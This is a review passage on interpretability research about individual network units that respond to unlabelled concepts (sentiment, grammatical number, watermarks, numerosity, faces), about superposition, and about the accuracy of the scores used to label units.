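*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports detectors for curves and for position in the image, such as "bottom background". It describes these detectors as features, which need not be single units.

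### Sentiment and grammar

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte (usually one character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had one layer of 4,096 units and no labels showing which reviews were favourable. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the units' values whether a text was positive or negative, using a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero, and found that one unit stood out as a predictor of sentiment.

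Radford and colleagues tested this unit on IMDB film reviews. A single cutoff on its value correctly classified 92.30% of them as positive or negative, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They conclude that almost all the sentiment information the network keeps is in this one unit. The comparison covers only what a simple classifier can extract, but the result is still striking because the network had learned only to predict characters.

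The researchers also fixed the unit's value while the network was writing. The network wrote favourable reviews when the value was 1 and unfavourable ones when it was −1, though some of the unfavourable reviews contained praise. The paper shows random samples but doesn't report how often the reviews matched the setting.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a network trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. To predict the verb correctly, a network must keep track of the subject's number, singular or plural, across the words in between.

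In this case the evidence of use came first. Lakretz and colleagues ablated the units one at a time and found two whose removal brought accuracy on the hardest sentences down to around chance. Unit 988 mattered only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones. They then worked out how the two units store number. Both belong to an LSTM, a type of recurrent network whose units have a memory cell, which changes with each word according to

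*C*ₜ = *f*ₜ · *C*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ · *C̃*ₜ

where *C*ₜ₋₁ is the old content, *C̃*ₜ is the proposed new content, and the gates *f*ₜ and *i*ₜ, each between 0 and 1, set how much of each goes into the cell. Ideally, the singular unit would work like this:

1. At "boy", *f* is 0 and *i* is 1, so the cell discards its old content and stores "singular", which this unit represents by a negative value.
2. At "near the cars", *f* is 1 and *i* is 0, so the cell keeps that value and ignores the plural noun.
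3. Just before the verb, the unit passes the value on, which makes "greets" more probable than "greet".

The measured gates follow this pattern closely, except that *i* is not quite 0 immediately after the subject.

Lakretz and colleagues identified unit 1150 as a candidate for controlling the gates. They first looked for units that helped to predict how deeply nested each word is in the sentence's grammatical structure, and unit 1150 was one of the strongest predictors. Its activity stays high from the subject to the verb, even when another verb comes in between, and then drops abruptly. While it is active, its connections to both number units push *f* towards 1 and *i* towards 0, so the number units keep what they have stored.

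Ten other units track the number of the most recent noun, which is enough for easy sentences but gives the wrong verb number after "the boy near the cars". Lakretz and colleagues repeated the analysis on versions of the network with different starting weights, and the key findings held.

Both language studies used LSTMs, and their results may not apply to today's large language models, which are transformers. Radford and colleagues suggest that an LSTM's gates, which act on each unit separately, may lead the network to represent a concept in a single unit. If so, a transformer could represent sentiment or number just as well without a single unit for either. The recent systems for language models described above look for features across a whole layer, so they don't show whether transformers have such units.

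### Watermarks and written characters

*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) searches for units that people would object to, unlike a scene classifier's unit for lamps. Its method generates artificial images that activate each unit as strongly as possible, compares how units respond to one another's images, and picks out the units that behave least like the rest. It doesn't need photographs or a list of concepts. This is an advantage for finding units that respond to something like a watermark, which may cover too little of a picture to pass the IoU cutoff.

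Three widely used networks trained on ImageNet have units that respond to writing, although ImageNet has no category for watermarks or writing. In ResNet18, the images generated for unit 154 resembled Chinese characters. The researchers then tested the unit on ordinary photographs and on copies with random Chinese characters inserted. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen picture with characters activates it more than a randomly chosen one without them 94% of the time. MobileNetV2 had at least four units for Chinese characters. DenseNet121 had one for Chinese characters and another, unit 427, for Latin letters.

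There is some evidence that the characters affect the output. Earlier researchers had linked Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's "carton" category. When Bykov and colleagues gave ResNet18 the artificial images for unit 154 and similar units, its most frequent predictions included "carton", "apron" and "broom". But those images could activate many other units, so the result is weaker evidence than an ablation would be.

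People often retrain such networks on new tasks, and units can keep their concepts afterwards. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier on scenes, 139 of 256 units kept the same label. Others switched to concepts more useful for scenes, such as two dog units that came to match horses and cows. Bykov and colleagues retrained DenseNet121 on chest X-rays. Although this changed all its weights, unit 427's AUC for Latin letters fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

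The method finds unusual units, which aren't necessarily unwanted. In a version of CLIP, it found six. One responded to white backgrounds. Bykov and colleagues could not show that the other five were undesirable, since these units seemed to respond to rare but natural things.

### Useful, irrelevant or a shortcut?

The table groups the main cases by the three senses of "unintended", based on whether a concept could help with the task, not on whether the network uses the unit.

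| Units respond to | Network's task | Sense of "unintended" |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes, lamps, buildings | Naming scenes | Useful but not labelled |
| Dogs in general | Naming objects | Useful, and close to the labels |
| Ovens, windows, parts of chairs | Generating kitchens | Useful but not labelled |
| Colours, textures, objects | Self-supervised image tasks | Mostly useful, as far as one can tell |
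| Sentiment | Predicting the next character | Useful but not labelled |
| Number and sentence structure | Predicting the next word | Useful, and number is close to a target |
| Chinese and Latin characters | Naming objects | Probably a shortcut |
| Latin letters, after retraining | Reading chest X-rays | Irrelevant or a shortcut |

Some of these concepts are close to the training task. ImageNet's labels include many breeds of dog, so a unit for dogs in general is close to what the network was trained to recognise. "Greet" and "greets" are different words, so the language model's training objective penalises it for getting a verb's number wrong, even though no word is labelled "plural". Sentiment is a better example of an unintended concept, because the network with the sentiment unit was trained to predict individual characters, and no single character is positive or negative.

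The watermark units are a shortcut if the network relies on them to recognise cartons. The letter unit in the X-ray network may or may not be a shortcut. If hospitals print different letters on their scans, the unit could help the network guess the hospital, much as the metal token did. If the letters have nothing to do with the diagnosis, the unit is an irrelevant leftover from ImageNet. Bykov and colleagues tested only whether the unit still responded to letters.

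None of these cases is a clear example of a single unit selective for an irrelevant concept, although researchers have used probes to find irrelevant concepts in whole layers. Researchers have also reported units in object classifiers that are selective for the number of items in a picture, which may be an example. Perhaps training seldom produces units for irrelevant concepts. But the searches could also have missed them, because they looked for objects, parts and materials, most of which help to tell scenes apart.

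## Why would a network learn concepts nobody asked for?

An object classifier has to give a photograph of three dogs the same label as a photograph of one, so it has no obvious use for the number of things in a picture. Yet researchers have reported units in such networks that respond to number. There are at least four explanations of how a network could come to represent a concept that nobody asked for, and they predict different things:

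- *Useful step*: the network needs the concept to work out its answer. The units should be rare or absent before training, and networks trained for different tasks should have different ones.
- *Shared features*: the concept doesn't help, but it resembles something that does. For example, a network that learns to recognise wheels because they help with trucks may also respond to Ferris wheels. These units should appear during training too, but their concepts should look like things the task requires.
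- *Leftover*: random weights already made the unit respond to the concept, and training never removed the response. The units should exist before training, which should leave them alone or weaken them.
- *Images and architecture*: any network of the same design would come to respond to the concept if it trained on similar images. The units should be much the same whatever the task, and should change when the images do.

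More than one of these can be true. A unit could start as a leftover and become useful later.

### Units that respond to number

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a convolutional network on ImageNet until it could name the object in 49.9% of new photographs, choosing among 1,000 categories. They then discarded the part of the network that names objects and ran pictures of dots through the rest.

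More dots usually cover a larger area, so a unit that responds to area can look like one that responds to number. To separate the two, the researchers used three sets of pictures. One had dots of roughly constant size, one kept the total area and the spacing the same for every number, and one had mixed shapes spread over the same outline. Each set had seven pictures for each of 16 numbers from 1 to 30, for a total of 336 pictures across the three sets.

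A unit here is one filter at one position, which is smaller than the units that network dissection labels. The last convolutional layer has 768 filters with 7 by 7 maps, which makes 37,632 units. A unit counted as number-selective if its activation changed significantly with the number of dots (p < 0.01), but not with the set of pictures or the interaction between the two. Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) met this test. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further away, much like number-selective neurons in monkeys.

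Nasr and colleagues also trained a small second network to judge, from the selective units alone, whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the units carry usable information about number. But the second network is a probe, and the researchers had removed the part of the original network that names objects, so the experiment can't show whether number affects how the original network names them.

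They concluded that number selectivity can be a by-product of exposure to natural images. If so, an untrained network shouldn't have it, but two studies found that it can. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) found number-tuned units after shuffling the weights within each of the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, a trained image classifier. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) compared their own network before and after training, using pictures of zero to four dots. Before training, 16.91% of its single-position units were number-selective, compared with 10.47% afterwards.

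A network with random weights can contain units that respond most to a particular number of dots. Some units will happen to respond more as dots are added, and others less. Suppose one unit's activations on 1, 10 and 30 dots are 0, 4 and 5, and another's are 5, 4 and 0. A unit in the next layer that adds them gets 5, 8 and 5, so it responds most to 10 dots.

It is less clear whether this also explains the trained network. Nasr and colleagues switched off the units whose activations simply rose or fell with number, and the tuned units were still there. But they switched off only units that had passed the test for number selectivity. Units that respond to dot area as well as number would have failed that test, and could still have supplied the rising and falling signals.

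Training did change something besides the count. Before training, 32.6% of the selective units responded most to the empty picture, compared with 20% afterwards, and preferences were concentrated at the two ends of the range. The units' average responses were also much less consistent, with a standard error of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 after training. So the leftover explanation accounts well for the existence of number units but not for how orderly they are in the trained network. (The totals also don't establish that the units selective afterwards were the same ones as before.)

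### Are the number units real?

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the number units are an artefact of testing with too few pictures. They repeated Nasr and colleagues' test with more pictures for each combination of number and set. The share of selective units fell from 9.6% with seven pictures to about 2% with 20, and to zero with 80. In an untrained version of the network, 12.8% of units were selective with seven pictures, and that share also fell rapidly as they added more.

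Luck alone can't explain why 9.6% of the units passed the test in the original study. If no unit responded to number, only about 1% would pass at p < 0.01, however many units the layer had.

The fall to zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because of how the test defines selectivity. To count as selective, a unit must show a significant effect of number and no significant effect of the picture set. More pictures make both effects easier to detect. A unit that responds strongly to number and very slightly to dot size can therefore pass with seven pictures, when the slight effect is too small to detect, and fail with 80. The result suggests that no unit responds to number alone, but some may still respond to number along with other features.

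But some units can pass the strict test. Zhang and Wu trained a network with the same architecture to report the number of dots, and 68.4% of its single-position units were number-selective. With 100 pictures per combination, about 60% were still selective. The units in the object classifier, by comparison, mix number with other properties of the picture. Even the counting network had learned something narrower than number, since its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when the objects varied 50% more in size.

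The later experiment by Nasr and Nieder complicates the criticism. They used 600 pictures for five numbers and three sets, which is 40 per combination if they divided them evenly. By Zhang and Wu's curve, very few units should have passed, but 10.47% did. However, the range of numbers was different, and an empty picture is easy to tell from one with a few dots, whatever the dots look like.

Dots are also unlike anything in ImageNet. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* compared a trained AlexNet with an untrained one on real-world scenes, and the results suggest that training matters more for such scenes than for dots. The proposed reason is that a network has to separate objects from their background to recognise them, and counting requires the same separation. This would make number selectivity a case of shared features. But the finding is about how groups of units encode number,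 so it doesn't settle where single number units come from.

### Faces before training

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) ran a similar search for faces in AlexNet with random weights. They showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. On average, 250 of the 43,264 single-position units in the last convolutional layer (0.58%) responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. At their threshold of p < 0.001, about 20 would do so by chance.

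Baek and colleagues chose the units for their response to certain pictures. Reporting only that response would be circular, so they also tested the units on four sets of new faces. The units again responded more to faces than to other objects. They responded less to scrambled faces than to whole ones, so they aren't just detecting eyes or skin texture.

These units are still much weaker than the object units in a trained scene classifier. The layer has 256 filters, each with 169 positions, so 250 face-selective units average about one position per filter. Baek and colleagues found that no single filter supplied most of them. Network dissection treats a filter with its whole map as one unit, so a filter that is face-selective at one position in 169 would hardly count as a face unit.

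Random weights are also more likely to produce selective units for some kinds of concept than for others. When Baek and colleagues tested the 1,000 ImageNet categories, they found selective units for only 39, including gazanias, which are daisy-like flowers. Categories tended to have more selective units when the random network placed their pictures close together (a correlation of 0.59). Visually simple and distinctive things, such as a flower seen from the front, are therefore the best candidates for selectivity left over from the random starting weights.

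The researchers trained networks on three sets of images to find out what training does to face units. The original ImageNet contains many faces but no face category. A reduced version had only 500 categories, none with recognisable faces, and an enlarged version had extra face images.

| Network | Face-selective units counted | Strength of selectivity compared with untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4,267 | – |
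| Trained without faces | 2,452 | Weaker |
| Trained on the original ImageNet | 3,561 | Weaker |
| Trained with added faces | 3,585 | Stronger |

Ordinary training weakened the face units without removing them, as the leftover explanation predicts. The training images seem to matter too, since more face units remained when the images included faces, even though none were labeled as faces. But the image set without faces also had half as many categories, so the missing faces may not fully explain the difference.

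The weakening matches the partial suppression of irrelevant properties that Hermann and Lampinen found in whole layers.

Training would plausibly weaken irrelevant concepts but not remove them. Before training, an irrelevant unit feeds into the category scores with random weights, so it adds noise, and reducing that noise lowers the loss. Training can do this by making the unit respond less to the concept, or by adjusting the unit's outgoing weights until its effects on the categories cancel, as they did for P, the airplane unit in the invented runway-and-harbour network. After that, the unit has no effect on the loss, so changing it further would not lower the loss.

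### What the task adds

In scene classifiers, by contrast, units that outline objects well enough to get a label develop through training. Zhou and colleagues applied network dissection to copies of a scene network saved during training, and found that units for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps. At 256 images per step, that is slightly more than one pass through the network's 2.4 million training photographs. Network dissection would miss weak or position-specific selectivity of the kind that Baek and colleagues found, so the units may have had some of it before training.

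A network might learn these concepts because of its task, or because any training on photographs produces them. The self-supervised networks described earlier had many texture units and few object units, although nearly all shared the scene network's basic architecture. This suggests that photographs and architecture alone don't produce object units, at least in networks of that size, though the training images often differed as well. Colour units fit that explanation better. They were the largest group in the first layer of all four vision transformers, whose training tasks had little in common.

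Retraining offers some evidence for shared features. Zhou and colleagues compared the old and new concepts of the 117 units that changed when they retrained an object classifier on scenes:

| What the old and new concepts had in common | Units |
|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colours | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear pattern | 8 |

One unit, for instance, switched from responding to white dogs to responding to waterfalls. Training often seems to build a new concept from visual features the unit already responds to, and the unit may keep its other responses to those features. However, any of four kinds of resemblance counts in this comparison, so many unrelated pairs of concepts would have something in common.

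### Why one unit and not many?

None of the four explanations accounts for why a concept should have its own unit. A layer could represent airplanes just as well by a pattern across many units, or a *direction*. If the activations of a layer's 256 units are the coordinates of a point in 256-dimensional space, each unit is one axis, and a direction is any weighted combination of units.

In 2017, Bau and colleagues considered two possible explanations for why single units match nameable concepts. One is that most directions in a layer's activation space match such concepts, so single units do too. Earlier work had suggested this by finding that random combinations of units were as interpretable as single units. The other explanation is that training aligns concepts with individual units in particular.

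To decide between them, Bau and colleagues rotated the space, replacing every unit with a weighted combination of all the old ones. Take a layer with only two units, *a* for airplanes and *l* for lamps. One possible rotation is

*u* = 0.8*a* + 0.6*l*

*v* = −0.6*a* + 0.8*l*

An airplane alone, with *a* = 1 and *l* = 0, gives *u* = 0.8 and *v* = −0.6. A lamp alone gives *u* = 0.6 and *v* = 0.8. The layer has lost no information, because the next layer can recover *a* as 0.8*u* − 0.6*v* and *l* as 0.6*u* + 0.8*v*. But *u* now responds to both airplanes and lamps.

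They applied a random rotation of this kind to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and ran network dissection on the result. The rotated units matched 80% fewer different concepts. The number of matched concepts fell steadily as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times each on a scene network and an object network. The number of concepts dropped in both, but it dropped more in the scene network, which had matched more concepts before rotation.

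To check that the rotated layer was still useful, they also froze a scene network up to that layer, then reset and retrained the layers above it. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A network can therefore work about equally well with far fewer nameable units.

The rotation test is good evidence that units are special compared with *random* directions, but it doesn't show that they are the best directions. Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit for several concepts with the best rotated unit. The single unit usually had the higher IoU, but the rotated units were still random combinations. Nobody had trained a combination to fit airplanes as closely as possible, and one trained that way might well have a higher IoU than unit 150.

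Units are probably special because of the simple function that each one applies to its sum. In these networks, the function is usually max(0, *x*), which sets negative values to zero and acts on each unit separately. If one unit responds to airplanes and another to lamps, the network can cut off weak, accidental responses to airplanes without affecting responses to lamps. It can't do this if both units respond to both objects. Radford and colleagues' suggestion about an LSTM's gates is based on the same idea.

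The training method also affects which concepts units learn. *Batch normalization* rescales each unit's activations during training to a standard average and spread. When Bau and colleagues added it to their scene network, accuracy barely changed (50.5%, compared with 50.0%), but the units matched significantly fewer concepts. They guess that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes while it learns. Removing *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, led to more texture units and fewer object units. Neither change affects the task or the photographs, so the explanations above can't account for these differences.

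### When concepts share a unit

Many units are polysemantic, which is odd if separate units are convenient. One reason may be that there aren't enough units for each feature to have its own. In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping patterns of activation.

Two units are enough to represent three features. Suppose an airplane activates only unit 1, a lamp only unit 2, and a dog both. The next layer can calculate three scores from the activations *u*₁ and *u*₂:

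- airplane = max(0, *u*₁ − *u*₂)
- lamp = max(0, *u*₂ − *u*₁)
- dog = max(0, *u*₁ + *u*₂ − 1)

| Picture shows | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | Airplane score | Lamp score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Airplane and lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scores are perfect as long as each picture shows one thing, but the network can't distinguish an airplane and a lamp together from a dog. If airplanes and lamps seldom appear in the same picture, this causes few errors, and in return the network can represent a third feature. However, both units are now polysemantic, and no unit responds only to dogs, although a probe could identify every picture that shows only a dog.

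If concepts share units for lack of space, a wider layer should help separate them. Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, and its units matched many more distinct concepts, while the network's accuracy stayed about the same. Widening the layer further to 1,024 and 2,048 units made no significant difference. The network may by then have separated every concept that helps it classify scenes, or this architecture may be unable to separate more. They also removed the fully connected layers that normally follow, so the experiment didn't test width alone. And it counted the concepts that units match rather than how many concepts each unit responds to.

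Concepts can also end up sharing a unit by accident, even when there are enough units for each concept to have its own. This is called *incidental polysemanticity*. Suppose that each concept happens to activate one unit slightly more than the others at the start of training, and that training strengthens this lead until the unit represents the concept. If two concepts start with the same most active unit, that unit will come to represent both. With 50 concepts and 512 units, there are 1,225 pairs of concepts, and each pair has a 1 in 512 chance of starting with the same unit, so the expected number of shared pairs is about 2.4. The chance that no two concepts share a unit is about 8%.

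Under superposition, we would expect a unit to combine concepts that seldom occur together, since these interfere least with each other. If the sharing is incidental, the pairs should be arbitrary and should change when the network is retrained from different random weights. Bau and colleagues trained their scene network several times from different starting weights and found similar numbers of concepts each time, but they did not compare which concepts shared a unit.

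Some units that look polysemantic may respond to a single visual feature with no common name. In a larger scene classifier, Bau and colleagues found one unit that was active on both horses and dogs, and another that was active on both white ellipsoids and jets. A jet's fuselage is roughly a white ellipsoid, so the second unit may respond to only one feature.

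## How accurate are the labels?

A researcher could reasonably give the label "jet" to the unit that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids, but the label would be right about only some of the unit's activations. Its accuracy depends on which activations the researcher counts, and researchers who counted differently have reached opposite conclusions about very similar units.

### The Monarch butterfly unit

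Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet. They kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly and compared several measures of selectivity on the same units. Their main example is unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer, where each unit has one activation per picture instead of a map of activations.

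Of the 60 photographs that activate this unit most, 59 show Monarch butterflies. That is a precision of 98%, well above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required. But the collection contains 1,241 photographs of Monarch butterflies, so 95% of them are outside the top 60. 
The unit doesn't activate at all for 72 of them.

A lower threshold catches more butterflies but also lets in other pictures. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest *informedness*:

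informedness = hit rate + correct-rejection rate − 1

Informedness is the hit rate plus the correct-rejection rate, minus 1. The hit rate is the share of Monarch butterfly photographs that activate the unit above a threshold, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of all other photographs that fall below it. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect unit scores 1. Unit 1199 scores 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the photographs above this threshold don't show Monarch butterflies.

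The 99% is the share of photographs passing the threshold that don't show the concept. The paper calls this a "false alarm rate", which is confusing because the term normally means the share of photographs without the concept that pass the threshold. That share can't exceed 18% here, because the informedness is 0.82.

The figure of over 99% also seems slightly too high, though correcting it makes little difference to the argument. Since 72 butterfly photographs have an activation of zero, at most 1,169 (94%) can exceed the threshold. An informedness of 0.82 then allows at most about 12% of the other photographs to exceed it. That is roughly 88,000 photographs, or 98.7% of all those above the threshold. The figure of over 99% does hold for the roughly 120,000 photographs that activate the unit at all.

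Another common measure compares a unit's average activation on one category, μ₁, with its average on everything else, μ₂:

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

In the next layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9 on this measure, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One unit scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but the largest group among the photographs that activated it most was orangutans, at 14%. A unit that is inactive on most photographs can score highly because a few activations are enough to make one average much larger than the other.

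"Monarch" is one of ImageNet's labels, so unit 1199 isn't a case of an unintended concept. But Gale and colleagues also tested units that network dissection had labelled "bus" in two networks trained to name scenes. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the three bus categories. In one network, the best of seven "bus" units had 53 buses among the 100 photographs that activated it most. In the other, the best of 17 "bus" units had 41 buses in its top 100, and ten of the units had fewer than ten.

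Only three in 1,000 randomly chosen photographs would show a bus, so a unit with 53 in its top 100 is strongly selective. Some of the other 47 may also show a bus, since ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. But several of these units have only two buses in their top 100, which is hardly enough to call them bus units.

### What "detector" means for the airplane unit

Unit 150, the airplane unit, looks like a detector because it separated ImageNet's airplanes from its other categories with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is (informedness + 1) / 2, so the butterfly unit, which Gale and colleagues present as a warning, scores higher, at 91%.

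Both results can be right, because they answer different questions. Balanced accuracy weights airplanes and other pictures equally, however rare airplanes are. Someone who sees that the unit is active wants to know how likely it is that the picture shows an airplane. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the share of other pictures above the threshold, and *p* the share of all pictures that show airplanes, this probability is

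*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate are both 85.6%, *f* is 14.4%. For ImageNet, where about one picture in 500 shows an airplane, the formula then gives the figure of about 1% mentioned earlier. The result is very different where airplanes are more common:

| Share of all pictures that show an airplane | Share of pictures above the threshold that do |
|---|---|
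| 50% | 86% |
| 33% | 75% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 0.2% | 1.2% |

Bau and colleagues illustrate the unit with a plot of 1,000 airplane photographs and 1,000 others. This plot corresponds to the first row of the table, where the unit looks best.

Calling the unit a "detector" therefore means only that an activation above the threshold multiplies the odds of an airplane by about six. On ImageNet, this raises the probability of an airplane from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 85.

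The last row probably understates the label's accuracy, though, when the label is used to explain why the network called a picture a runway, because airplanes are much more common in pictures of runways than in ImageNet. If a third of runway pictures showed an airplane, 75% of the runway pictures above the threshold would show one. But this assumes that the unit responds to an empty runway no more often than to an average ImageNet photograph, and a unit partly tuned to tarmac would respond more often.

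Gale and colleagues suggest a stricter use of the word "detector". A unit could count as a detector if, at some activation threshold, it responds to most pictures of the category and most of the pictures it responds to belong to the category. To meet this standard with its hit rate of 85.6% on ImageNet, unit 150 could respond to no more than about 0.17% of other pictures, but it responds to 14.4%. Gale and colleagues concede that the choice of definition is a question of terminology, but readers will probably understand "airplane detector" in the stricter sense.

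Some labels fail even the modest test of whether a unit responds more often to images that fit its label than to other images. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) made this comparison on new images. A "crosswalk" unit responded to 88.8% of crosswalk images and 28.2% of other images, so its activation multiplies the odds of a crosswalk by about three. A "pillow" unit responded to 98.2% of pillow images but also to 61.3% of other images. A unit labelled "dishcloth, paper towel" responded to 18.1% of matching images and 37.0% of other images, so its activation is evidence against the image showing what the label describes.

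### Freiesleben's objections to network dissection

Freiesleben finds network dissection impressive as a story but weak in its details. He first objects that the overlap scores (IoU) are low. Even the best units that Bau and colleagues displayed in 2017 scored only about 30%.

The ceiling on the IoU partly explains the low scores. With the 2017 threshold, a unit for a concept that covers 0.15% of positions can't score above 30%, so a score of 30% could be the best possible for one concept and mediocre for another. A 13-by-13 map is also too coarse to follow the outline of an airplane closely. Neither limit explains a score of 5% on a concept of intermediate size.

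He also objects that Bau and colleagues give no argument for the 4% cut-off. He seems to be right when the cut-off is used to name particular units, since their defence of it applies only to comparing networks.

His third objection concerns the number of units per concept. In a ResNet, up to 37 units match "airplane", while only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit at all. Having so many airplane units suggests that some of their labels are too broad, though it doesn't make any of them false. The six lamp units that Zhou and colleagues found, for example, each preferred a different type of lamp. Having 37 units for one concept also makes it hard to say what any one of them contributes to the output, which ablation could test.

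### Different pictures, different labels

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used network dissection to label the same units of a scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both collections are part of Broden. Of the 123 units they labelled with both, 60 got very different labels.

| Unit | Label from ADE20k (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
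|---|---|---|
| 318 | computer (0.079) | TV (0.251) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two pairs as similar. That is fair for a computer and a TV. But someone would need to know whether a unit responds to airplanes or to runways before saying that the network recognised a runway by detecting an airplane.

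One likely cause is that the collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. A unit that responds to horses can only be labelled "horse" if the collection has enough images of horses.

Another possibility is that the units are polysemantic, and each collection brings out a different concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this, because the label from one collection usually scores below 0.04 on the other. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a concept that covers too little of a collection can't reach 0.04 there, however well the unit detects it.

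One recommendation is to label units with images similar to those the network was trained on. This makes sense for describing how a unit behaves in normal use. But such images also contain whatever usually accompanies the concept, so they won't show whether a unit responds to the airplane or the runway.

### Scores that miss a wrong label

A label can be wrong by being too broad, like "animal" for a dog unit, or too narrow, like "black cat" for a cat unit. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 scores for labels can detect these two mistakes. They start from a list that shows which inputs contain the concept that best fits a unit, and damage it in one of two ways:

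- In the *missing-labels test*, they delete each entry with a probability of one half. This imitates a concept that is too narrow.
- In the *extra-labels test*, they add random inputs until the list is about twice as long. This imitates a concept that is too broad.

A damaged list should get a lower score. A scoring method passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units from image and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

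As an example, take a perfect airplane unit and 100,000 pictures, 200 of which show airplanes. (The IoU here counts whole pictures instead of pixels.)

| Score | Correct list | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activating pictures that have the label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of labelled pictures that activate the unit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy of the unit as an airplane classifier | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
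| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Zhou and colleagues and Gale and colleagues call the first score "precision". It didn't decrease for any real unit in the extra-labels test. The second score is the activation rate that Ji and colleagues use, and it decreased for only 46% of units in the missing-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so they call the first score "recall" and the second "precision".

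Balanced accuracy fails one of the tests whichever way it is calculated. It often misses labels that are too narrow when the unit is used to predict the concept, as with unit 150, and labels that are too broad when the concept is used to predict the unit's activity. In the example, narrowing the label by deleting 100 airplanes from the list leaves the unit responding to as many unlabelled pictures as labelled ones. Yet balanced accuracy falls by only 0.0005, because those 100 pictures are a small fraction of the 99,900 unlabelled ones. Unit 150 could therefore respond to birds as often as to airplanes with little effect on its score of 85.6%.

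Five scores passed both tests: IoU, F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Plain accuracy failed both because most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the unit, and those inputs alone can make the score high.

The choice of inputs also matters. To save computation, some studies of language models calculate the correlation on a sample that is half strongly activating text and half random text. Correlation then fails the extra-labels test, because the sample contains too little ordinary text to show that a label is too broad.

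Network dissection does well here because the IoU catches both mistakes. However, Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing is necessary but not sufficient. Failing isn't always disastrous either. The same researchers also measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones on units whose correct label is known, such as the output units of a classifier. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1. The IoU and balanced accuracy with the unit as classifier both got 0.81, and the precision that Zhou and colleagues used got 0.67.

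### Units with several concepts

A one-word label for a polysemantic unit is usually too narrow. Suppose a unit responds to 100 pictures of horses and 100 of dogs. The label "horse" fits only half of the pictures that activate it. But if horses activate the unit a little more strongly than dogs, the 60 pictures that activate it most could all show horses. The label's precision on those 60 pictures would then be 100%, even though it leaves out the dogs.

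A label that fits a unit's strongest activations may not fit most of its weaker ones. "Monarch butterfly" fits 59 of the 60 photographs that activate unit 1199 most strongly, but only about 1% of all the photographs that activate it. The next layer receives the weak activations too, so the label describes only a small part of what the unit passes on.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduced a method that gives each unit of a language model five descriptions instead of one:

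1. Run a large collection of text through the model and take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, spread evenly over that range.
2. Sort the excerpts into five clusters by meaning.
3. Have a language model describe what the 20 most active excerpts in each cluster have in common.

An earlier study called one unit in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, "possibly monosemantic", meaning it might respond to only one concept. PRISM's descriptions of this unit include quantities and time periods, personal experiences and opinions, and indefinite articles.

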